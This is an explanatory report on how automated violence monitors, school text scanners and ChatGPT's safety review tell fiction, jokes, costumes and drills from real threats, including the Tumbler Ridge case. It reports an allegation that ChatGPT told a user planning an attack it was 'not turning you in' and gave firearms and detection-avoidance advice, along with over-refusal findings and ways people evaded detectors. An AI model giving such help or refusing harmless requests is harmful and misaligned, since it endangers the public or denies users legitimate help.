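Ordinary street life is easier for monitors to classify. *Efficient Human Violence Recognition for Surveillance in Real Time* reports a test on 87 harmless videos from street cameras in Peru, in which the detector raised one false alarm. In that video, two people are talking when one falls and the other tries but fails to catch them. The researchers found the scene confusing even for a human viewer. An operator might still want to see it, because the person who fell may need help.

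### Costumes that hide the person

A costume can also cause a miss by hiding the person inside it. In the best-known story, US Marines evaded a detector from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Paul Scharre tells it in the book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose gives the details in *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*.

Marines spent six days walking around in front of the system so that engineers could train it to recognize people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach and touch it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 meters, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him. The detector had learned what walking people look like, and these Marines looked different. Researchers call it distributional shift when a system encounters situations unlike those in its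 training data.

Scharre told Task & Purpose in 2023 that the result no longer reflected what the technology could do. A detector trained on a wide range of people and postures would probably have spotted the people doing somersaults.

There is little direct evidence on whether the problem persists on public roads, where driverless cars meet children in costume every Halloween. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) raised the question of how clothing affects pedestrian detection, but had no data on the same person in different clothes. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) found that one person standing at the roadside in clothing designed to confuse a car's detector was not enough to make the whole driving system fail.

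Indirect evidence suggests that darkness, size and posture may matter at least as much as the costume. In the simulations in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, fog made detection worse, most of all for children. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several detectors missed people more often when they stood with their legs together or were seen from the side. *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (Hüger, 2026) proposes separate tests for conditions that include low light, glare, distance and dense crowds. A group of small children in dark costumes on an October evening could combine several of these conditions, even if none of the costumes hides the wearer's human shape.

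The same weakness could affect a school's monitor. Software that uses posture to help identify a weapon has to locate the person's shoulders and elbows first, and it may not be able to if the person is wearing an inflatable dinosaur costume.

### A gun the cameras did not catch

Camera monitors can also miss real guns when no one is in costume or pretending. On January 22, 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing a 16-year-old classmate, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. The district had installed Omnilert's gun detection software in all its schools the year before, under a contract worth about $1 million. The software issued no alert before the gunfire began, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026).

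The district and the company explain the miss differently. A district spokesperson told Musa that it happened because of the shooter's position relative to the cameras, and said elsewhere that the shooter wasn't close enough for an accurate reading. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, said that the gun was not visible and that the software had not malfunctioned. Gizmodo reports that the software did detect guns that day, but they belonged to the responding police officers.

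The right fix for a school depends on why the detector missed the gun. If the gun was in view but too small in the image, more cameras, sharper images or a lower threshold might have caught it, although a lower threshold would also cause more false alerts about objects like clarinets. If a jacket or bag hid the gun until the last moment, changing the camera detector's settings would not have helped. Marlow told Musa that attackers often conceal a weapon until very shortly before they use it, which leaves little time for an alert to help. A few days after the shooting, the district began installing weapons scanners at the school's entrance, which can find guns that a camera can't see.

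In May 2026, Antonyous Henin, a student injured in the shooting, sued Omnilert and the company that installed the system. According to NewsChannel 5, his complaint alleges that Omnilert promised to detect firearms "before a shot is fired," and that after the shooting it removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added a warning about false alerts.

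## Text monitors facing fiction, jokes and threats

Someone planning an attack may write about it months before carrying a gun past a camera, so a text monitor can in principle give a much earlier warning than a gun detector. But it also has to sort through far more harmless material, because almost all students write something violent at some point, in a story, a history essay or a joke, while few ever bring a replica rifle to school.

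### From word lists to whole conversations

The simplest text monitor searches each message for words on a list, such as "kill" or "bomb," and raises an alert when it finds one. It costs almost nothing to run, and anyone can see why it raised an alert. But it will flag an essay on *Macbeth* and a complaint that "this homework is killing me," and it will miss a possible threat such as "Don't come to school on Friday."

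A classifier learns from examples instead. Developers collect thousands of texts, people label each one as threatening or harmless, and the model learns which combinations of words go with which label. It can learn that "this homework is killing me" is harmless. However, the labelers usually don't know what the writers went on to do, so they record only whether a text looks like a threat. The classifier therefore learns to predict how a text will strike a reader rather than whether its writer will become violent.

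A language model can read a whole conversation, and an operator can tell it in plain language what to look for. It can recognize that the victim has been a fictional duke since the first page, or that an ugly remark is a reply to someone else's joke. Having a model read everything is expensive, so companies combine methods. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models (which work through a problem before answering) and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material.

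Suppose a student types, "On Friday I'm bringing my father's gun to school." The sentence could open a short story or end a message to a friend. A monitor that has only the sentence must give it the same score in both cases, just as a camera monitor must score identical footage the same on ordinary days and costume days. A title and a chapter number would help, but anyone can type those, and Davidson found the same weakness in every sign of sincerity. A teacher's memory of setting the assignment is better evidence. The text doesn't show whether the father owns a gun or locks it up.

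Fiction and danger can also go together, as when a student writes a short story, for a real assignment, about killing a classmate he actually hates.

Details in a text can help show whether its writer is planning violence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students in a large district write 10,000 violent passages a year and that 5 of them come from students who are planning violence. Three of those 5 passages name a real person as the victim, as do 200 of the other 9,995. A real name then has a likelihood ratio of about 30, which is strong evidence. Even so, only 3 of the 203 passages with a real name, or about 1.5 percent, come from a student with a plan. That justifies having a counselor talk to each writer, but sending police to all of them would include 200 students who had no plan.

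### What school software flags

Thousands of American school districts use software such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. According to Newsday, the software runs day and night and looks for signs of bullying, self-harm, suicide and violence.

The best public figures on false alarms come from Lawrence, Kansas. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used a public records request to count more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts there in ten months, about four a day. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms caused by homework.

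If about a third of the alerts concerned something real, Gaggle did much better than the invented district above. But the officials were counting every kind of problem, so the share of alerts that involved a planned attack is unknown and probably tiny. The figures also leave out any problems Gaggle missed. School officials told the public that the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, and if even a few of those students would otherwise have died, many people would accept a lot of flagged homework. Outsiders can rarely check such claims because the vendors keep their false-alarm rates private.

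In some of the Lawrence alerts, the software had little context for the students' work. It flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health." It also flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity and deleted them from the students' accounts, so the students needed backup copies to show that it was wrong. A monitor that deletes what it flags can destroy the evidence that would clear someone. The district later adjusted its settings to reduce false alerts, and a group of students sued over the surveillance.

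A false alarm had much worse consequences at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee in August 2023. Friends had been teasing a 13-year-old girl about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she isn't. When one of them asked in an online chat what she was doing on Thursday, she wrote, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning. According to her parents' lawsuit, officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and her parents could not speak to her until the next day. A court later ordered eight weeks of house arrest, 20 days at an alternative school and a psychological evaluation.

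Her mother, Lesley Mathis, called the joke wrong and stupid, and blamed technology that flags words regardless of context. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, blamed the way the school used his product, saying he wished it had been "a teachable moment, not a law enforcement moment." Both views have some merit. The message contains a day, a group of victims and the word "kill," and a monitor that ignored it would be hard to defend. But the teasing was in the same conversation, and an adult could have read it in a minute. A law Tennessee passed that year made it harder to take the time to check, because it requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Staff who stop to find out whether a message is a threat may worry that they are breaking the law.

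Lurye also describes a Florida girl who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the comment, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. At a school in West Palm Beach, two students typed something threatening about a teacher and then deleted it. Lightspeed had already recorded it, and another student said staff took the two away about five minutes later. Deleting a sentence is some evidence that the writer reconsidered it, so a monitor that reports the sentence should also report the deletion.

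The number of alerts depends heavily on local settings and practice. In Polk County, Florida, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety program received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts in four years. Lawrence got more than twice as many in ten months. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of alert, but differences between the students can hardly explain a gap that large. In Polk County, 72 of the alerts, about one in seven, led to a child's involuntary hospitalization under a Florida mental health law. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember the experience as traumatic. Some of the hospitalizations may well have been necessary, but the totals don't show how many.

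### Transient and substantive threats

Schools had to tell jokes from threats long before they had software for it. In the early 2000s, Dewey Cornell, a forensic psychologist at the University of Virginia, and his colleagues developed the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines, which many American schools now use.

The method depends on distinguishing transient threats from substantive ones. A transient threat expresses no lasting intention to hurt anyone. It may be a joke, a figure of speech, or something a student shouts in anger and takes back an hour later. A threat is substantive if the intention lasts beyond the moment, which a specific plan, a weapon, an accomplice or repetition over several days would suggest. If the team can't decide, it treats the threat as substantive.

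The team starts by getting the exact words and interviewing the student, the person threatened and any witnesses. It then tries to resolve the threat as transient. If the student gives a believable explanation, withdraws the threat and makes amends, the case can end there, with or without punishment. Otherwise, the team warns the intended victim, contacts the parents and takes precautions. A threat to kill someone or use a weapon also calls for a mental health assessment and a police investigation. After that, the team writes a safety plan for the student and keeps checking whether it works.

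*Guidelines for Student Threat Assessment* (Cornell, Sheras and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of the method in 35 Virginia schools, where staff used it on 188 threats in one year. They resolved 70 percent as transient. In follow-up interviews, principals knew of no threat that a student had carried out. This is encouraging, but the evidence is weak because students carry out very few threats anyway and the study had no comparison group.

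Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) then ran a randomized trial in 40 schools, following 201 students who had made threats. In schools trained in the method, the odds that a student received counseling were about four times as high as in the other schools, and the odds of a long suspension were about a third as high. This is good evidence that the method makes schools less punitive and more likely to help, but the trial can't show whether it prevents shootings, which are so rare that detecting any effect would require a vast number of schools.

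An assessment team at Fairview would have asked the girl what she meant and her friends what came before. It would probably have called the threat transient within the hour, and could still have disciplined her for an offensive joke.

A text monitor can do part of the first step very well, since it has the exact words, the time and the surrounding messages. It can't do the rest, because it can't search a locker, find out whether the girl and her friends get along, or see whether an apology is sincere. A chatbot could ask a user, "Are you serious?", but the user can type any answer, and the chatbot has no witness to check it with. Cornell's method relies on the student's reaction to being asked, and nobody has asked the student yet when the alert goes out.

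### What the law asks about a threat

In the United States, the First Amendment protects most violent talk but not true threats, meaning serious statements that the speaker intends to commit unlawful violence. An early Supreme Court case on the distinction was *Watts v. United States* (1969). An 18-year-old had told a rally that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. The Court called this political hyperbole rather than a true threat, noting that the remark was conditional and that the crowd had laughed.

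In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning he was aware that others could take his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway. Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he didn't know, some saying he wished she would die. Colorado's courts had asked only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening, and the Supreme Court ruled that this was not enough.

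The majority worried that a purely objective test would lead people to withhold lawful speech for fear of being misunderstood. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, answered that a reasonable-person test already considers context, and that the new rule makes it harder to protect recipients of threats. Her point has some force, because victims are just as frightened when the sender doesn't realize he sounds threatening. But the majority's rule better protects people like the Fairview girl, who might never have imagined that anyone would take her seriously.

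Presenting a threat as art is not a complete legal defense. Anthony Elonis posted violent verses about his estranged wife on Facebook in the style of rap lyrics, some with a note that they were fictitious. In 2015 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction under a federal statute because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would read the posts. An appeals court then upheld the conviction because the evidence showed that he knew how his wife would take the posts. The verses alone could not have shown this, but she had already obtained a court order against him and he kept posting.

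A jury can judge a threat using witnesses, earlier messages and months of investigation, while a text monitor may have one post and a few seconds. Even with more time, a monitor should not use the legal test as its rule for alerts. Under *Counterman*, a court considers whether the speaker was aware that his words could be taken as threats, not whether he meant to carry them out. A man who knowingly terrifies a former partner with his messages has made a true threat, even if he has no plan to touch her. A teenager who writes out an attack plan in a private document has not made one, because nobody was meant to read it, but he may still be dangerous. Threat assessors distinguish between making a threat and posing one, and text monitors need to find the people who pose one.

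### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to tell the Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account.

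On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five children and an educational assistant, Shannda Aviugana-Durand, before killing herself. Another 27 people were wounded.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Ann O'Leary, the company's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. O'Leary (2026) wrote that reviewers had looked at the account and "did not identify credible and imminent planning."

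"Credible" refers to how likely the violence is, and "imminent" to how soon it will come. The attack was eight months away when OpenAI banned the account, so even a reviewer who had known that it would happen, and when, could have concluded that it was not imminent. Police need an imminence test when they decide whether to break down a door, but the test suits a text monitor badly because a monitor's main value is early warning.

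OpenAI also had reason to be cautious. It told the Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause. The arrest at Fairview is an example of that distress. The warning is also easy to overrate in hindsight. The public knows about this debate because an attack followed, and doesn't know how many similar debates ended with a ban and no violence.

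The police had information that would have helped OpenAI's reviewers. The Journal reports that officers had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A reviewer who knew that would have started out thinking real violence was much more likely. The police didn't know about the chats. A referral might not have prevented the attack, since officers had already stepped in more than once, but it would have given the police both sets of facts.

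The ban achieved little. After the police released the attacker's name, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in April, writing "I believe an apology is necessary" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). By early September, OpenAI faced 30 new suits over the shooting and more than 50 consumer harm suits overall (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). British Columbia sued later that month over the company's failure to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuit From British Columbia Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting*).

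The suits dispute OpenAI's account of why nobody called the police. They allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to do so, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). An amended complaint of December 8 alleges that a unit of threat-assessment professionals had urged a report, and that the company's leaders feared liability if the chat logs came out. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the reviewers read the text correctly and the failure came after their review. The failure at Kenwood also came after review, but there the police were called when they should not have been.

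### What part the stories played

The December complaint quotes chat logs that OpenAI tried and failed in court to keep secret, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. It alleges that much of the chats was fiction. The attacker repeatedly asked ChatGPT for violent stories in which she was the killer, according to The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026). One was a "novella," and another described an attack on an unnamed mall. The complaint also mentions a fake news story and a fake Wikipedia entry, according to ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026).

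Users can disguise real planning as fiction, and by the same account, much of what she wrote was not fiction. The complaint alleges that she told ChatGPT she planned to attack a real mall in Edmonton, that it replied that it was "not turning you in," and that it gave her practical advice about firearms and, after the ban, about avoiding detection.

OpenAI disputes this account. In a motion to dismiss the suits, filed two days before the amended complaint, it accepted that the messages involved violent content but said that the plaintiffs had quoted them selectively. It said that the full record of one quoted conversation shows ChatGPT refusing to engage and imploring her "to get help immediately," and that none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs.

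That last point may matter in court, where the plaintiffs have to connect OpenAI's conduct to their own injuries. It is less useful for judging how dangerous she was, because a person can be close to violence without having named a target. O'Leary made the same point when explaining in the letter why OpenAI loosened its rule.

It is unclear whether the employees who argued in June 2025 were arguing about stories. The Journal described "scenarios involving gun violence," which could mean fiction, fantasy or plans. The Canadian Press dates the stories to the months before the attack, so some or all of them may have come from the second account, which OpenAI linked to her only afterward. The case therefore doesn't show that reviewers mistook a plan for a story.

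If the allegations are accurate, though, the case shows why sorting each message into "fiction" or "real" would have been a poor method. Many people ask chatbots for violent stories, so one such request barely raises the odds that the user is dangerous. A long series of stories with the user as the killer should raise them more, and the same series alongside a stated plan and questions about real guns should raise them a great deal. A monitor that set the stories aside as harmless would miss that pattern.

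### How OpenAI now treats fiction and intent

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that reviewers might refer a case involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that by February 2026 the company had made its criteria "more flexible" because a user may never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. She added that under the new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases.

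OpenAI set out its wider approach that April in *Our commitment to community safety*. People talk about violence in ways that are "fictional, historical, political, personal, or potentially dangerous," and the company trains ChatGPT to recognize the difference. The policy doesn't forbid violent fiction, but it draws a line where a conversation moves toward threats, harm to others or real-world planning. ChatGPT is also meant to leave out detailed instructions that could help someone cause harm, even in an otherwise acceptable discussion.

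Leaving out such instructions is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. A murder scene rarely needs working instructions, so a novelist loses little, and ChatGPT doesn't have to judge whether the user really is a novelist. The company still has to decide what to do about the user, and intent matters a great deal in that decision.

OpenAI's automated tools flag a conversation, and a trained reviewer reads it with the surrounding messages and the user's behavior over time. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may not fully capture "intent or nuance." The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or refer it for a deeper investigation under structured criteria. If that investigation finds an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police. The old test therefore still applies, and whether OpenAI notifies the police depends largely on how flexibly reviewers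 interpret "imminent."

These reviewers have more text than one of Cornell's teams but almost no other information. The policy describes no interview with the user or with anyone who knows the user. A later change partly fills that gap. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to a teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. A parent may know at once that the "plan" is a screenplay, or that a gun is missing from the cupboard.

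Reviewers also need time to read flagged conversations. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. If that is right, a better classifier could worsen the backlog by sending more conversations to the same few people.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced some limits that don't depend on the user's intent. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and won't reconstruct them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons even when nothing suggests they mean harm. With these limits, ChatGPT doesn't have to judge intent, which it can't do reliably, but honest users, such as a student writing a history paper, get less help.

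ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if that happens repeatedly. A crime writer working on a book about a serial killer could look much like someone fixated on violence. But losing a chat is a small harm, so OpenAI can reasonably end one on much weaker evidence than it would need to call the police.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one referral per million. The figure isn't broken down by outcome, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people were dangerous and how many had written a story. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, and the most useful number it could include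 is a count of referrals that police found groundless.

### How well models tell violent talk from violent intent

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries," short notes that a model writes about earlier warning signs so that ChatGPT can use them in later chats. OpenAI tested the new system on conversations written to imitate high-risk situations. In cases of harm to others, safe responses improved by 16 percent within a single long conversation. Across several conversations, on the model that was then ChatGPT's default, they improved by 52 percent. The gain was probably larger across conversations because, without notes, a model starts each chat with no information about the last one.

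These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. An improvement of 52 percent could mean going from 60 safe responses in 100 to 91, or from 20 to about 30. The figures also measure how ChatGPT replies, not whether the company's monitors alert a reviewer. And like the acted fights in AIRTLab, the test conversations were imitations, so they are limited by their creators' ideas of what danger looks like.

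The notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters because an error in a note can carry over into a user's later chats. If a note records "user plans to poison husband" and leaves out that the user is writing a play, every later question about mushrooms will look more suspicious than it should. OpenAI reduces this risk by keeping the notes only for a limited time and using them only for serious safety concerns.

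Models can also mistake harmless requests for dangerous ones. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) built a test called XSTest from 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process or how to kill a character in a video game. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38 percent of the safe questions outright. GPT-4 refused far fewer, so the problem came partly from training choices.

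Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) made a much larger test, OR-Bench, with 80,000 harmless prompts that a model might wrongly refuse. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. This suggests that many developers had made their models safer largely by making them refuse more prompts of every kind, which is like lowering the threshold on a school's gun detector. All these models are now old, and current ones probably do much better on such questions. In OpenAI's 2026 tests, users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary responses written with and without the safety notes.

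Questions about Python processes are also the easy cases, since a competent reader can tell from the words alone that nobody is in danger. The student's sentence about a father's gun is harder because the words fit both a harmless reading and a dangerous one. A benchmark made from prompts can't measure how well a monitor handles sentences like that, because researchers would need to know what the writers later did and would need to include many violent stories by people who never hurt anyone.

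A model can also miss danger by mistaking a sincere statement for play. In 2025 OpenAI gave the example of someone who hasn't slept for two nights and enthusiastically says they can now drive around the clock. The company warned that ChatGPT might take this for play and go along with it, reinforcing a dangerous belief. A monitor that made the same mistake would have no reason to raise an alert.

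## Drills and exercises that must be told apart from emergencies

A realistic drill can look exactly like an attack on camera, but its organizer can tell the monitor's operator about it beforehand. Other staged conduct, such as a play fight or a murder scene that a novelist writes with a chatbot, often has no organizer and happens without notice. A declared exercise is a drill that its organizer has announced to the monitor beforehand, through a channel the monitor can verify.

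Emergency services already mark their drills in several ways. People have lost or misheard those markers, which has sometimes led to a false warning of nuclear attack.

### Markers in messages and in speech

The Common Alerting Protocol (CAP) is a standard format for emergency warnings. One CAP message can set off sirens, phone alerts and television captions together. OASIS's *Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010) requires every message to have one of five status values.

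| Status | Who should act on the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | Everyone it addresses | A reviewer confirms a gun in the cafeteria |
| Exercise | Only the designated participants in an exercise | A simulated gun report starts a lockdown drill |
| System | Nobody outside the alert network, which uses it for internal functions | A server reports that it is online |
| Test | Nobody, because it is a technical test | A technician checks that alerts reach every phone |
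| Draft | Nobody yet | A prewritten lockdown message still lacks a room number |

CAP has separate fields for status and certainty. Certainty values include "Observed" and "Likely" (a probability above about 50 percent). A drill message can therefore describe a gunman as observed and still have the status "Exercise." A monitor that returns a single score can't make this distinction. If an operator lowers the score during a drill, a low number could mean that no gun is visible or that one is visible and somebody has announced a drill.

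The format only marks messages, however, so it can't show that a replica rifle in a corridor is part of a drill. The marker also has to stay with the message at every step between the sender and the reader. In Stafford County, the alert from one school's drill reached the other schools without any sign that it was a drill.

American broadcasting has a similar problem with "live code tests," in which stations transmit the same codes as in a real emergency. The regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), allows these tests. Its *Report and Order and Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2018) requires organizers to warn the public first, coordinate with police, fire services and emergency call centers, and, where technically possible, say in the message that it is only a test. Often only the audio can include this statement. The older part of the network passes alerts from station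 to station and builds the on-screen text from the codes alone, so the text omits the word "test" and a deaf viewer could see a tornado warning that looks entirely real.

Organizers often say "exercise, exercise, exercise" before and after a simulated spoken message. Participants need a way to report a real emergency, because a cry for help may be part of the script. Under a template published by the National Academies, they say "real-world emergency." Anyone who sees a participant seriously hurt tells the nearest controller, one of the staff running the exercise, and then helps if able. An ambulance crew that is not taking part stays on site throughout. Under another National Academies template, two named officials decide whether to pause the exercise and when to resume it.

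### A simulated war on live screens

On November 9, 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, reported a mass Soviet attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, traced the warning to simulated attack data that had entered the live warning computers by mistake. The test's planners had intended to use an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force.

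The false attack appeared at the same moment on screens at the bomber command and the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) gives these details and explains that software was running a simulated attack to test the computers when its output somehow moved to the regular display. It rejects the popular story that somebody loaded the wrong tape. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

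Other sensors exposed the mistake. In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, describes three phone calls to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The first reported about 250 missiles and the second 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, the third reported that other warning systems showed no launches. That check was possible only because those systems stayed on during the test and people kept watching them.

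NORAD then built a separate test facility for $16 million to keep simulated data out of the live system. A school can likewise run technical tests by feeding recorded clips to a separate copy of its monitor, but a drill has to take place in the real corridors, in front of the real cameras.

On June 3, 1980, routine messages that checked NORAD's communication lines caused another false alarm. The messages had the same format as missile warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty component replaced some zeros with other digits, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD later switched to an ordinary test format, which is much safer because a single wrong character can't turn a test into a warning.

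### "This is not a drill"

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency ran a missile drill while the night shift was handing over to the day shift. A night-shift employee phoned the warning center and played a recorded message that began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise." The message also contained the text of a real alert, including the words "THIS IS NOT A DRILL," according to an FCC official's Senate testimony, *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018). One day-shift officer later said he had heard those words but not "exercise."

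*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, by the state's investigator (Oliveira, 2018), reports that the drill checklist called for a simulated siren but a real login to the public alert software. One menu in the software offered both "Test missile alert," which went only to the agency, and "Missile alert," which went to the public. The officer chose the second. The software then displayed a confirmation prompt, quoted by the FCC as "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The question would fit a test just as well, and he clicked yes.

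Within three minutes, the center was telling the counties that there was no missile. The alert was not canceled until 8:13 a.m., and canceling it only stopped more phones from receiving it. People who had already received it got no correction, because the checklist had no procedure for sending one. The agency posted a correction on social media 13 minutes after the alert, according to Benton Institute's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*. The official correction to phones and broadcasters took 38 minutes.

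The officer's colleagues said he had confused drills with real events at least twice before, and the agency fired him. But Oliveira also blamed weak management controls and poor software design, and the evidence supports that. Staff had run the drill 26 times without a false alert, so they could easily have thought it was safe, even though it depended on nobody mishearing a recording. As McGinnis points out, requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the alert, since only one officer thought the attack was real. The day supervisor might also have caught the mistake, but was out of the room and had assumed the night shift would run the drill.

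Davidson's argument about the actor who shouts "Fire!" explains how a drill came to include the words "this is not a drill." Someone writing a realistic warning copies whatever real warnings contain. The FCC later advised agencies to drop the phrase from exercises, according to WLRN's *FCC On Hawaii's Bogus Alert* (2018). This helps only if every agency follows the advice, and people writing drills could copy the phrase "real-world emergency" in the same way.

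A text monitor that searched for "not a drill" would classify the Hawaiian recording as real, while one that searched for "drill" would dismiss a genuine warning that contained "this is not a drill." A language model would probably detect the contradiction but couldn't resolve it from the words alone. It should report the conflicting phrases to a person who can call the sender.

### Apps that turn police radio into crime alerts

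Some phone apps now use AI to turn emergency radio traffic into public alerts. One of them, CrimeRadar, summarizes audio from first responders and maps possible incidents. On December 9, 2025, it falsely alerted users that a 17-year-old had been shot in downtown Columbia, Missouri, according to KBIA's *AI crime app spreads false report of downtown shooting* (2025). Police said the app had transcribed radio traffic from other jurisdictions, according to KMIZ's *Columbia Police Department warns of AI dangers following false shooting report* (2025).

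In Bend, Oregon, the app reported that an officer had been shot. The officer was at "Shop with a Cop," an event at which police take children to buy toys. An official quoted in Futurism's *Radio Slop* said the software had mistaken the name for "shot with a cop." A "man down alarm" had also gone off during the event, according to the Athol Daily News, which cites a BBC investigation. The alarm may have made the error seem more plausible. A rival app, Citizen, turned a "motor vehicle accident" into a "murder vehicle accident" and published AI-written alerts before a human had reviewed them, according to 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review*.

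Better transcription and location data would prevent many of these mistakes, which involve wrong words or wrong places. A drill is harder because the app could transcribe every word correctly and still send a false alert. If the organizers say "exercise" only at the beginning and end, an app that summarizes one transmission from the middle will miss it. Saying the word in every transmission would help both software and people who tune in late.

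Emergency services can also move their radio traffic to channels that don't air publicly, so that the apps can't pick it up. A Colorado fire district plans to do this, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *AI-generated alerts in Colorado apps reported inaccurate fire and shooting incidents*. This also keeps reporters and residents from hearing about real emergencies. CrimeRadar told the Athol Daily News that it updates or removes a report when an agency points out a discrepancy but, as in Hawaii, removing a false alert doesn't inform people who have already read it.

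### How to declare an exercise to a monitor

Suppose a school plans a lockdown drill in its east wing on Thursday from 10:00 to 10:30, with one police officer playing the attacker and carrying a training rifle. The procedure below adapts existing markers to that situation. The middle column lists what current standards, rules and exercise templates provide. The right-hand column is inference, based partly on the failures in Hawaii and at NORAD, and a school should test it before relying on it.

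| Step | Existing practice | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Send an authenticated notice | CAP messages can have digital signatures, and American broadcast equipment must reject invalid ones | A notice that the operator can't verify has no effect |
| 2. Limit the place and time | CAP has fields for area, start and expiry | The notice names the cameras it covers |
| 3. List the expected people and actions | Exercise plans set out participants and activities | The operator treats anything not on the list as on any other day |
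| 4. Label alerts and still deliver them | CAP keeps an alert's status separate from its content | The monitor stays on, and a person receives every alert |
| 5. End the notice automatically | Broadcast equipment must reject expired alerts | Every notice must have an expiry time, which CAP leaves optional |
| 6. Provide a way to declare a real event | Participants say "real-world emergency" | The phrase cancels the notice immediately for every camera |

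The first step, ignoring exercise notices that can't be verified, reverses a rule that makes sense for warnings. OASIS tells receiving systems not to reject a signed message merely because they can't verify the signature, and the FCC doesn't require signatures, partly because a system might then discard genuine warnings. People could die if a real warning is ignored. Accepting a false exercise notice is more dangerous than ignoring a genuine one, because a false notice could make a real attack look like a drill. If a genuine notice is ignored, the operator just handles the drill's alerts as usual.

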